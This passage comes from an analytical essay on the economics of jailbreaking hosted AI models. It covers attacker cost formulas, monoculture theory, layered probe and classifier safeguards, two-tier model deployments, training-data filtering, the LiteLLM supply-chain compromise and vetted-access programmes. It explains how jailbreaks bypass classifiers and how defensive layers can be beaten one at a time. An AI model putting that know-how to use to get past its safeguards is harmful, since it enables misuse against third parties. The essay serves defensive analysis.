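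The heavy rows combine figures from different models. Grok 4.5 may not be able to do the work that costs $168, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that resisted FAR.AI's search, failed at Zero Energy every time. Nobody seems to have published the cost of a universal jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public use.

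The model had other advantages that a real attacker might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A jailbreak might also make the model less reliable. If it cut the success rate by 40%, which was the average drop in Zhu and colleagues' agent test, each success would cost $280 instead of $168.

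But inference is getting cheaper. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, needed a median of $429 and 42.6 hours to solve the same network. If a $14,200 break were spread over 100 tasks, it would make up a quarter of the total cost with GPT-6 Astra and 46% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If every run cost as little as the fastest one, about $50, the break would make up 74%. So as models become cheaper to run, safeguards that make a break expensive account for a larger share of an attacker's costs.

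### Bans, patches and budgets

Suppose a replacement account costs $50 and lasts for 100 cheap tasks. For 1,000 tasks, the attacker then needs ten accounts, which cost $500, more than the $206 jailbreak and all the inference combined. If the provider banned each account after three tasks, accounts would cost about $17 per task.

Account bans add more to a large operation's costs than an expensive jailbreak does. Raising the jailbreak's cost, F, from $206 to $14,200 adds about $14 to each of 1,000 tasks but only 14 cents to each of 100,000. Banning accounts after three tasks instead of 100 adds about $16 to every task, however many there are. Bans don't work against an attacker who can get free accounts or who buys stolen ones in bulk.

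After a patch, the attacker has to pay F again. If the provider patched each jailbreak after 20 heavy tasks, and each new one cost as much as the last, 100 tasks would take five jailbreaks. The jailbreaks would then add $10.30 per task at the lower price and $710 at the higher one. For the fixed cost, n is therefore the number of tasks completed before the patch, which may be much smaller than the number the attacker wanted to complete.

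The formula also gives the number of tasks that a budget B can pay for:

n = (B − F) ÷ (m + a/k)

An attacker at RAND's OC2 level, who has up to $10,000, could pay for a $206 jailbreak and 58 heavy tasks. If the jailbreak cost $14,200, the same attacker couldn't afford it. The price difference would matter little to a criminal group at OC3 with $1 million, which could pay for 5,951 tasks with the cheaper jailbreak and 5,867 with the more expensive one.

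If ten OC2 attackers split the $14,200, each would pay $1,420 and have enough left for 51 tasks. Together they could attack 510 networks, although none could have attacked even one alone. A high fixed cost keeps small attackers out only if they can't pool their money or buy from a reseller.

### Human labour and open-weight models

An attacker can also hire people instead of breaking a model. The AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, its earlier and easier network. At an illustrative $200 an hour, that is $4,000 per network. Zero Energy would probably take people longer, so the comparison makes human attackers look cheaper than they would be.

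If the break costs $206, the model is cheaper than hiring people even for one network, at $374 against $4,000. If the break costs $14,200, hiring people is cheaper for up to three networks, and the model is cheaper for four or more. For 100 networks, hiring people is cheaper only if the break costs more than 100 × ($4,000 − $168), or $383,200. A safeguard that would deter an attacker with a single target may therefore be far too weak to deter one with a hundred.

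An open-weight model has no provider to ban the attacker, and removing its refusals costs little, so F and a are both close to zero. The attacker pays only for running it, but may have to run it several times for each success. If m₀ is the cost of a run and s is the chance that a run succeeds, the cost per success is m₀/s. The shared break is cheaper when

F/n + m + a/k < m₀/s

Suppose an open-weight model costs $60 a run and succeeds one time in five, so each success costs $300. Over 100 tasks, using the stronger model costs about $170 a task with a $206 break and $310 a task with a $14,200 break. The cheaper break is clearly worthwhile, while the more expensive one becomes worthwhile only from the 108th task. If the open-weight model can't do the task at all, spending more on runs won't help.

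### The volume formula

Cost limits what an attacker can afford, but time may run out first. The number of malicious queries can't exceed

queries ≤ query rate × containment time

and a quota or a shortage of computing power may set a lower limit. Dividing by the number of queries per task gives the largest number of tasks.

Someone who can send up to two queries a second for 24 hours before the provider cuts them off can send 172,800 queries. The earlier estimate was 5,400 prompts for a novice's weapons project, so this would be enough for 32 projects. An account quota of 20,000 queries would reduce that to three. Both figures are upper limits, because many of the queries may be harmless or useless.

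A heavy task also has a minimum duration. If a provider closed all of an attacker's accounts after 12 hours, fewer than half the runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's speed would have finished, even if the attacker had started a thousand at once. Cutting the containment time from three days to two would reduce the number of completed tasks by at most about a third, while cutting it below five hours might prevent all of them. An interrupted run can still do damage, for example if the model has already copied some of the victim's passwords.

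Someone who steals the model's weights is limited only by computing power. With 100 copies running at once, each taking 15.4 hours per network, the thief could attack at most about 156 networks a day for as long as they kept going.

### What carries over from older theory

Security researchers worried about shared failures long before chatbots. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared Microsoft's dominance to a monoculture, a farm that grows only one crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread very quickly because nearly all computers had the same flaws. The trade group that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

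Geer and colleagues distinguished between spare machines, which protect against random faults such as a failed disk, and different kinds of machine, which are the only protection against an attack that works on every machine of one kind. This distinction applies directly to hosted AI models, because their copies are all the same kind of machine. They also pointed out that attackers don't have to buy the computers they take over. Similarly, someone who jailbreaks a model gets the use of training that the developer spent a fortune on.

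The analogy does not extend to who gets hurt. A worm harmed the people who ran Windows, and a company could protect itself by running something else. The victim of a compromised AI model may never have used it. A hospital that buys its AI from one provider is not protected from a ransomware gang that has jailbroken another provider's model. Customers who choose the most popular model therefore create a risk for outsiders, who have no say in the choice.

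Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later criticized its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He noted that the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and patches. Copies of a hosted model differ much less, so the monoculture argument fits them better than it fit Windows computers. But a provider can also patch all the copies at once, which Microsoft couldn't do with other people's computers.

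A closer precedent for the cost formula comes from the economics of cybercrime. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, and non-scalable if the cost doubles too. Mass email fraud is scalable, but a con that requires researching each victim is not.

By this test, 1,000 cheap tasks with a $206 break are fairly scalable, because doubling them raises the total cost from $306 to $406, or 33%. Doubling the 100 heavy tasks raises the total by 99% with the same break, and by 54% with the $14,200 break. A shared break makes getting past the safeguards scalable, but each heavy task must still return at least what it costs to run.

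Cheap inference could affect who gets attacked. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper that Herley presented, argues that an attacker with costs for each target has to choose victims worth more than average. If hiring people costs $4,000 a network, only targets with expected takings above $4,000 are worth attacking. At $170, a target worth a twentieth as much becomes worthwhile. The price of skilled labour used to give some protection to organisations worth between those two amounts, and cheap inference may remove it.

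The attacker still has to find the victims who will pay. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 is both vulnerable and profitable, and yields $100,000. At $4,000 an attempt, the attacker needs one success in 25 to break even. Under Herley's formula, the attacker must therefore rely on signs that are about 400 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. At $170 an attempt, a ratio of 17 is enough. Herley puts the same ratio at about 14.5 for mammograms, so an attacker using cheap inference would need to be only slightly better at identifying victims than a mammogram is at detecting cancer.

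Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's next choice, and any mistake in the ranking affects both firms. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm chooses from an independent one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

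Similarly, firms might all pick the best AI model for good reasons and create a collective risk that none of them considered. The theorem also suggests that a second check adds less if it comes from the same model, because both checks may make the same mistake. But the theorem concerns ordinary errors in hiring and gives no estimate of the harm from a jailbreak. Even in hiring, the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

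### Attackers may lack something else

One objection to worrying about shared breaks is that something other than access to a model may be holding attackers back. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most internet users escape harm because a mass attack has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that work in a particular case lose money overall.

Stolen bank passwords are Herley's main example. Thieves can collect them in huge numbers, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. So the thief needs a money mule, who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't take back. Each mule is usable only once or twice, so the number of mules limits how much thieves can steal. This may explain why stolen passwords reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Other kinds of access were also hard to turn into money. A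 network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

This objection is strong for profit-seeking criminals. If a gang can collect from only five victims a month, a jailbreak that opens 100 networks still produces only five paid ransoms that month. If collecting from each victim costs another $5,000, the $14,200 break makes up less than 3% of the cost of each completed crime, so halving or doubling its price won't change much.

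Herley's examples are old, though, and mostly involve stealing from individuals. Ransomware, which he mentions only as a possible strategy, lets criminals demand payment without access to the victim's bank account. A spy who copies a ministry's files also doesn't need a money mule, and Herley separates financial crime from attacks like this, which succeed as soon as the attacker gets in.

Sharing a break also makes it more likely to reach people who already have the other things an attack requires. Most novices who want a biological weapon lack the materials and laboratory skills, and a jailbreak doesn't provide the materials. If one would-be attacker in 1,000 has both, a jailbreak used by ten of them will probably reach nobody who can finish the project, while one used by 10,000 will reach about ten people who can. Analysts can therefore rely less on scarcity to prevent harm as a break spreads.

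### Other models may do the job

A second objection is that fixing one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another. Open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by only four to seven months and cost much less to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

This is a good reason to count only the harm that a break adds. If an open-weight model can do a task for $200 and a jailbroken one can do it for $170, the break saves the attacker $30 a task. The break adds harm only if that saving leads to more attacks. A provider that spent millions on safeguards for such a task would mostly be protecting its own reputation.

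The objection is weaker for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as breaking into Zero Energy. If only two or three models can do a task, a break on one of them makes a large difference until others catch up. The AI Security Institute adds that its measurement of the gap can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Four months is also long enough to do a lot of harm, since an attacker who ran only ten heavy tasks at a time could finish almost 1,900 in 120 days.

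Having several closed models of similar ability doesn't help, because attackers can pick the least protected one. Schneier similarly argued that networks tend to be only as secure as their weakest part, so adding a different kind of machine can make them less secure. Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard requiring every frontier model to resist jailbreaks that are already public or easy to find. This would raise the minimum effort attackers need, which no single provider can do if a competitor's model stays easy to break.

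### One place to watch

The third objection is that sharing one model can help the defender. If every attacker uses the same hosted model, the defender can monitor that model and stop the misuse there. Schneier borrowed Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and "guard that basket". He argued that one system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff have set up.

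A workshop for the US Air Force reached a similar conclusion about office computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports that a monoculture would protect against badly chosen settings, which the experts believed to be the most common weakness, because specialists could get one configuration right. It would also amplify attacks on flaws in the software itself. A jailbreak exploits a flaw of this second kind. (Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, is not the Schneier of the monoculture debate.)

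When attackers share one jailbreak, the provider can stop them all with one patch. How much this helps depends on the chance of detection. Suppose 100 attackers each complete one task in turn, and the provider has a 10% chance of catching each one before the task is done. If they all use different jailbreaks, about 90 succeed. If they share one jailbreak and the provider patches it at the first detection, nine succeed on average.

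If the chance of detection is 0.1% per task, nearly all 100 tasks succeed with separate jailbreaks, and about 95 still succeed with a shared one. Herley observes that scalable attacks are hard to hide because they reach so many people, which suggests that sharing a jailbreak widely will raise the chance of detection. But a jailbreak, unlike a mass email, doesn't have to reach its victims, and a small group can keep one private and use it rarely.

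The provider also has to act faster than the attackers. A heavy task that takes 15 hours gives the provider some time to notice and stop it. But at 17 calls a second, the average rate in Google's largest reported key theft, an attacker can ask 1,000 short questions in a minute and will still have the answers after a patch the next morning.

A single point of control is also an attractive target, because an attacker can justify spending more on a break that serves more tasks. It therefore becomes harder to guard as it becomes more valuable. The Air Force workshop noted that servers in one place are easier to monitor, but that they usually share a layer of software, and an attacker who compromises that layer controls them all. The objection fails for stolen weights, because the provider can neither monitor them nor switch them off.

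## Designing a deployment so that one break exposes less

A provider can't rule out a break, but the deployment's design determines how much an attacker gains from one. The main choices are how many safeguards to use, whether the public gets the same model as vetted specialists, what the model learns in training, and how many keys to keep in one place.

### Layers that fail separately

Timm and colleagues recommend adding other checks to back up the filters on requests and answers. A reasoning monitor checks the reasoning that many models write before answering, which can reveal that a model is about to help with a harmful request even if it then encodes the answer. Other monitors check activations, the numbers inside the network as the model writes. Timm and colleagues think these monitors can be harder to bypass than text filters, because activations may still reveal what the model is computing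 when the wording is disguised.

For two layers, A and B,

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, and an attacker trying candidates at random needs 100 attempts on average. If B misses half of what A misses, 5% get through and the attacker needs 20 attempts. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with A alone.

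Even if the layers' misses are unrelated, the attacker may not need 100 tries. If the service's response shows which layer blocked a request, the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Getting past A takes about ten tries, and getting past B takes about ten more if the wording that worked on A can stay fixed. The total is then about 20, because the tries add instead of multiplying. A provider can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks the request.

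Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely different layers of defense agreed on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. One layer was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations. Its scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than two separate classifiers matched each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the researchers chose the best mix for each pair using the test data.

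However, the probe and the classifiers learned from largely the same synthetic examples, which came from one set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the rules omit a dangerous topic, every layer may miss it.

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, the probe is a first screen that uses little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then decides whether to refuse. The other 94.5% never reaches the classifier, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough gets past both layers. The probe's threshold for escalation is low, though, and it escalates about 110 exchanges for each one refused.

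The main gain from this arrangement is its low cost. The table compares it with three earlier designs.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Refusals per million production requests | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
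| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then a classifier (Constitutional Classifiers++) | 3.5% | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

The advertised 40-fold saving in computation is relative to the most computationally demanding design, in the second row. Compared with the older system, the saving is about 29-fold. Sharma and colleagues reported that their original classifiers added 23% to the computation required. If the older system in the table added as much, the new one would add less than 1%.

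The new system refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original classifiers had refused 0.38%. Some of the new system's refusals were presumably correct, so its rate of false refusals was at most 0.05%. The probe doesn't explain the improvement, since the two preceding designs didn't use it and refused even fewer requests.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. At the older system's rate, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak in roughly 1,700 hours. But testers in the same programme didn't find one for the two-classifier design either, and outside experts later found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

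More layers can also mean more false refusals. If each of two layers can block a request alone and each wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, together they may wrongly block up to 0.1%. Averaging their scores avoids some of these refusals, but then one layer's confident mistake can outweigh the other's correct warning. Much of the published evidence on defences also comes from tests outside production services. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found that researchers test defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they test attacks.

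### One model in two versions

Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions still share the same underlying model.

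When a classifier detects a risky request to Fable, a weaker model answers it instead, so the public can still use the full model for most work. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and by August Opus 5 was handling the blocked biology requests. An attacker whose requests keep triggering the classifier gets help only from the weaker model.

A jailbreak that the classifier misses gets an answer from the same weights that Mythos customers use. So the split means fewer people can use the dangerous capabilities without a jailbreak, but it doesn't reduce what a successful jailbreak can reach. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic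 technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not expect it to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

A bypass tested the split within days of its launch. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Its other models were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Vetted organisations lost Mythos because of a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Some American ones got it back after government approval on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

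Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon bypass exposed very little. Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may unlock only those requests and leave the dangerous ones blocked. Anthropic also tried the exploit task on eight other models, and all of them could do it, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the bypass added little, but a universal jailbreak would unlock the dangerous requests too, whatever the safety margin.

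The margin also inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. A classifier added after the Amazon report blocked that technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%, but Fable still couldn't be used for professional biology research.

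What counts as a break can also change. By September, Fable 5.1 let every customer search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to what the June bypass had unlocked. The harm a jailbreak adds therefore depends on what the public version already does on request.

The alternative is to give the public a weaker model and keep the strongest one for vetted customers. A jailbreak of the public service would then reach only the weaker model, but the public would lose the stronger model's help with harmless tasks. The table compares these designs with a third, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data.

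| Design | Jailbreak of the public version | Stolen key for the restricted version | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with two sets of safeguards | The strongest model | The strongest model, with fewer safeguards | The strongest model |
| A weaker model for the public | The weaker model | The strongest model, with fewer safeguards | Whichever model the thief reaches |
| One model trained without dangerous material | What the model can still do | No separate version to steal | What the model can still do, until the thief retrains it |

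### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without classifiers or refusals, but can't extract dangerous knowledge the model never learned. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data without having to predict which jailbreaks attackers will invent.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. Anyone who downloads the weights still gets a model that is far better at hacking than the previous one.

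This is likely because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and fix a bug has much of the skill needed to exploit one, and a developer can't remove that skill without making the model much less useful to programmers. Some dangerous knowledge in biology may be easier to separate from general knowledge of the field because it is more specialised.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. The models did worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten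 times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

That is a strong result compared with other safeguards, but the retraining took little computation. It required about 12 billion billion calculations, by the usual rule of six per weight per token. A single modern AI chip running at a sustained 400 trillion calculations a second could do this in about nine hours. A state with stolen weights could train for far longer, so it might find collecting enough dangerous text harder than paying for the chips.

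The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance after a search tool had found it. Filtering therefore protects less when the information is public and the model can browse the web. It also affects every user, including vaccine researchers and security teams with good reasons to ask. A provider can loosen a classifier for a customer it trusts, but it would have to retrain a filtered model to give that customer the missing knowledge.

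### One gateway or several

Customers also have to decide how much one break exposes. A company that uses several AI providers often routes all its requests through its own gateway. The gateway holds the providers' keys, so employees don't need copies, and the company can set spending limits, keep logs and cut off users in one place. But anyone who breaks into the gateway may get all the keys.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, was downloaded 95 million times in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. These contained a program that searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, including those in environment variables, the settings where developers often keep API keys. The program then sent what it found to an address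 that looked like LiteLLM's own.

PyPI blocked the poisoned versions after about 40 minutes. At that month's average rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded LiteLLM about 88,000 times in that period. The number of victims was probably much lower, because many downloads were of older versions and one company's automated systems can download the same package many times.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that attackers got into the company's systems through Trivy, a scanner it used to check its software for flaws. The attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM ran the compromised version because it hadn't pinned the scanner to a specific one. Trivy shared an environment with the tools that published new releases, and every step in that environment had access to long-lived publishing passwords. One compromised component could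 therefore affect LiteLLM's users and every service whose keys those users kept on the same machine as LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that customers who ran the official packaged gateway were not affected, because it specified exact versions of its components and didn't use the poisoned ones. The people affected had installed or upgraded LiteLLM without specifying a version. Some may not have known they were using it, because other AI tools installed it automatically.

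Splitting one gateway into several limits the worst case, though it may not lower the average loss. Suppose a company has ten keys and any gateway has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. With one shared gateway, the company has a 2% chance of losing all ten keys. With ten separate gateways holding one key each, it has an 18% chance of losing at least one key, but almost no chance of losing all ten. The expected loss is 0.2 keys a year in both cases. If ten small teams look after their gateways less carefully and the chance rises to 4% each, the expected loss doubles.

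These figures also hold only if the gateways fail independently. If all ten install a poisoned release on the same morning, the company loses every key. Waiting a day before installing updates would have avoided the March attack, but it would also leave a known flaw open for a day longer. Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for the components LiteLLM uses, along with fixed versions, separate environments for testing and publishing, and credentials that expire quickly. A company can apply the last two measures to its own gateway, so that a thief gets fewer keys and has less time to use them.

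Separation increases the risk of losing the weights when each site holds a copy of the model. Zhou and colleagues describe dedicated deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which a model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. This keeps each customer's traffic separate. But if ten sites each have a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will, and losing one copy exposes the whole model. It is therefore safer to spread out keys but keep the weights in as few places as possible.

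### Tests of a design

A design may limit a break on paper but not in practice. These tests can reveal the difference:

1. Run the same attacks with each layer switched off in turn. If switching off a layer lets no extra attacks through, it adds no measured protection. Then compare the share of attacks that get past all the layers with the share expected if their misses were unrelated.
2. Tell the testers which layer blocked each attempt, and let them combine what works against each one. Timm and colleagues recommend testing combinations because they are often more effective than single techniques.
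3. Give the public version's dangerous tasks to the same model without safeguards and to the weaker model that answers blocked requests. The difference between the scores is roughly what a universal jailbreak would add.
4. Retrain a filtered model on the missing material, and separately give it a search tool. Record how much text and computing it takes to bring the dangerous ability back.
5. Put decoy keys in every gateway and have testers take over one component. Count the keys they can reach, including those that belong to other teams.
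6. Publish a harmless test update internally and count how many gateways install it within an hour. If they all do, they would probably all install a poisoned one.
7. Shut down the public version in a drill and check whether vetted customers can keep working.

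## Limiting who gets access and how much each account can use

Misusing a hosted model requires an account, so a provider can reduce the risk by choosing who gets one and by limiting how much each credential can be used before someone reviews the activity. Checks on account holders do little against key theft. A usage limit still applies when a key is stolen, but it barely affects an attacker who needs only a few answers.

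### From open sign-up to identity checks

When sign-up is open, an attacker can easily get around a per-account quota by registering more accounts. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) lists free services that require only a disposable email address, with daily quotas from 20 to 14,400 requests per account. The novice in the threat model sends about 5,400 prompts over three months, or 60 a day, so three accounts at the service with the lowest quota would be enough. Most of these services run open-weight models, so the example shows the weakness of per-account quotas more than a way to reach a frontier model.

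Middlemen can break the trail that a required payment would normally leave to a real person. Fishbein describes some who take cryptocurrency without asking who the buyer is and then fund an ordinary account with the provider. The provider can still ban the account for abuse, but it learns nothing useful about the buyer, and a replacement account is cheap.

An identity check makes a banned account harder to replace, because the banned person needs someone else's documents. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It rejects photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and employee badges. If a verified account costs $500 on the black market and lasts for 100 tasks, it adds $5 to the cost of each task, whereas a $50 account that lasts as long adds 50 cents. The check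 establishes who opened the account but not what they want it for, and the holder can still lend or sell it.

### Vetted programmes

Vetting also covers whether the applicant has a good reason to want help that the provider normally blocks. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen their cybersecurity safeguards for customers who can show such a reason. The table gives the rules as of early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's help pages for its Daybreak programme, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised to find its weaknesses.

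| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check; a second sign-in step; new API keys at least every seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 users; proof of professional testing; background checks; company-controlled devices |
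| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical infrastructure | Tests of systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users; a review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key |
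| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval; single sign-on, so that staff log in through the company's own system |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat individual applicants differently. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organisations, but the programme's rules include the model in every tier, and individual researchers can apply for one of those tiers, Defense Access. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, a tier in which GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Someone who passed the checks with a false identity would therefore gain more at Anthropic.

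Both companies also restrict resale, which could let many people misuse access approved for one customer. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or pass other people's requests through it. Anthropic will consider approving a security firm whose own staff use Claude on a client's behalf, but not yet a product that lets the client prompt the model.

Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. Anthropic's security programme leaves its biology safeguards in place, so a stolen security account would not by itself help someone who wanted a biological weapon. Life scientists apply to a separate programme. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls.

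Biosecurity researchers have made similar proposals. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool, and offering tools through an API so that the provider can oversee their use. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows from banks' rules against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their staff, whom they already vet, and the provider would screen outputs and look for suspicious patterns of use. The paper argues that both parts are needed because an identity check can't detect gradual misuse, and monitoring without verified identities can't establish who was responsible.

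### What vetting costs

Relying on institutions shuts out people who don't belong to one. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditations can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. It also removed some individuals' access after a fault in its verification process and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

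Legitimate users may also have to wait for access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. A company that first applies while hackers are in its network may get an answer too late. In August 2026, before its life-science programme opened widely, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models.

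Applicants give up privacy too. An outside company, Persona, stores the identity documents and selfies that Anthropic collects, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days for safety monitoring. A security team's prompts may describe flaws it hasn't fixed yet, so the stored records would be useful to a thief.

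A vetted account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because some safeguards are loosened for it. If a jailbreak search costs at least $14,200, the minimum FAR.AI gives, an attacker could reasonably pay thousands of dollars for a vetted account that answers the same requests.

This probably explains why the programmes have strict sign-in rules. A hardware security key is a small device whose secret can't be copied to another machine, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that users who don't comply return to standard model access. OpenAI's terms from August 2026 also make most customers pay for third parties' losses if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the rules. But OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the extra identification is not expected to prevent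 all misuse.

### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, a small group that communicated through a private Discord channel got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. This is the best-documented case of outsiders using a restricted model, and the group did not submit a false application. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they got in on the day Anthropic announced the access programme.

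One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's web address using details of Anthropic's practices from an earlier leak. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

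Stricter checks on customers would not have stopped this, because the group came in through a supplier. Checking each person's authorization at the model itself might have stopped it. If the reports are right, the group had access to a restricted model for days or weeks, which is worryingly long, and the public learned of it from journalists.

Approving more organisations gives outsiders more ways to get access. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did so in a given year.

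A restricted model can also leak as a file. While scanning for exposed servers, Fishbein found a desktop computer offering a leaked prototype of Mistral Medium that the French developer Mistral had never officially released.

### How much one key can draw

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens in a given period. A hard spending cap stops the service once the bill reaches a set amount, whereas an alert only sends a message. Unit 42 finds that many providers don't limit an account's total token use, because they don't want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. Victims then have little chance of recovering the money. KPMG considers company keys without a spending cap especially valuable to thieves.

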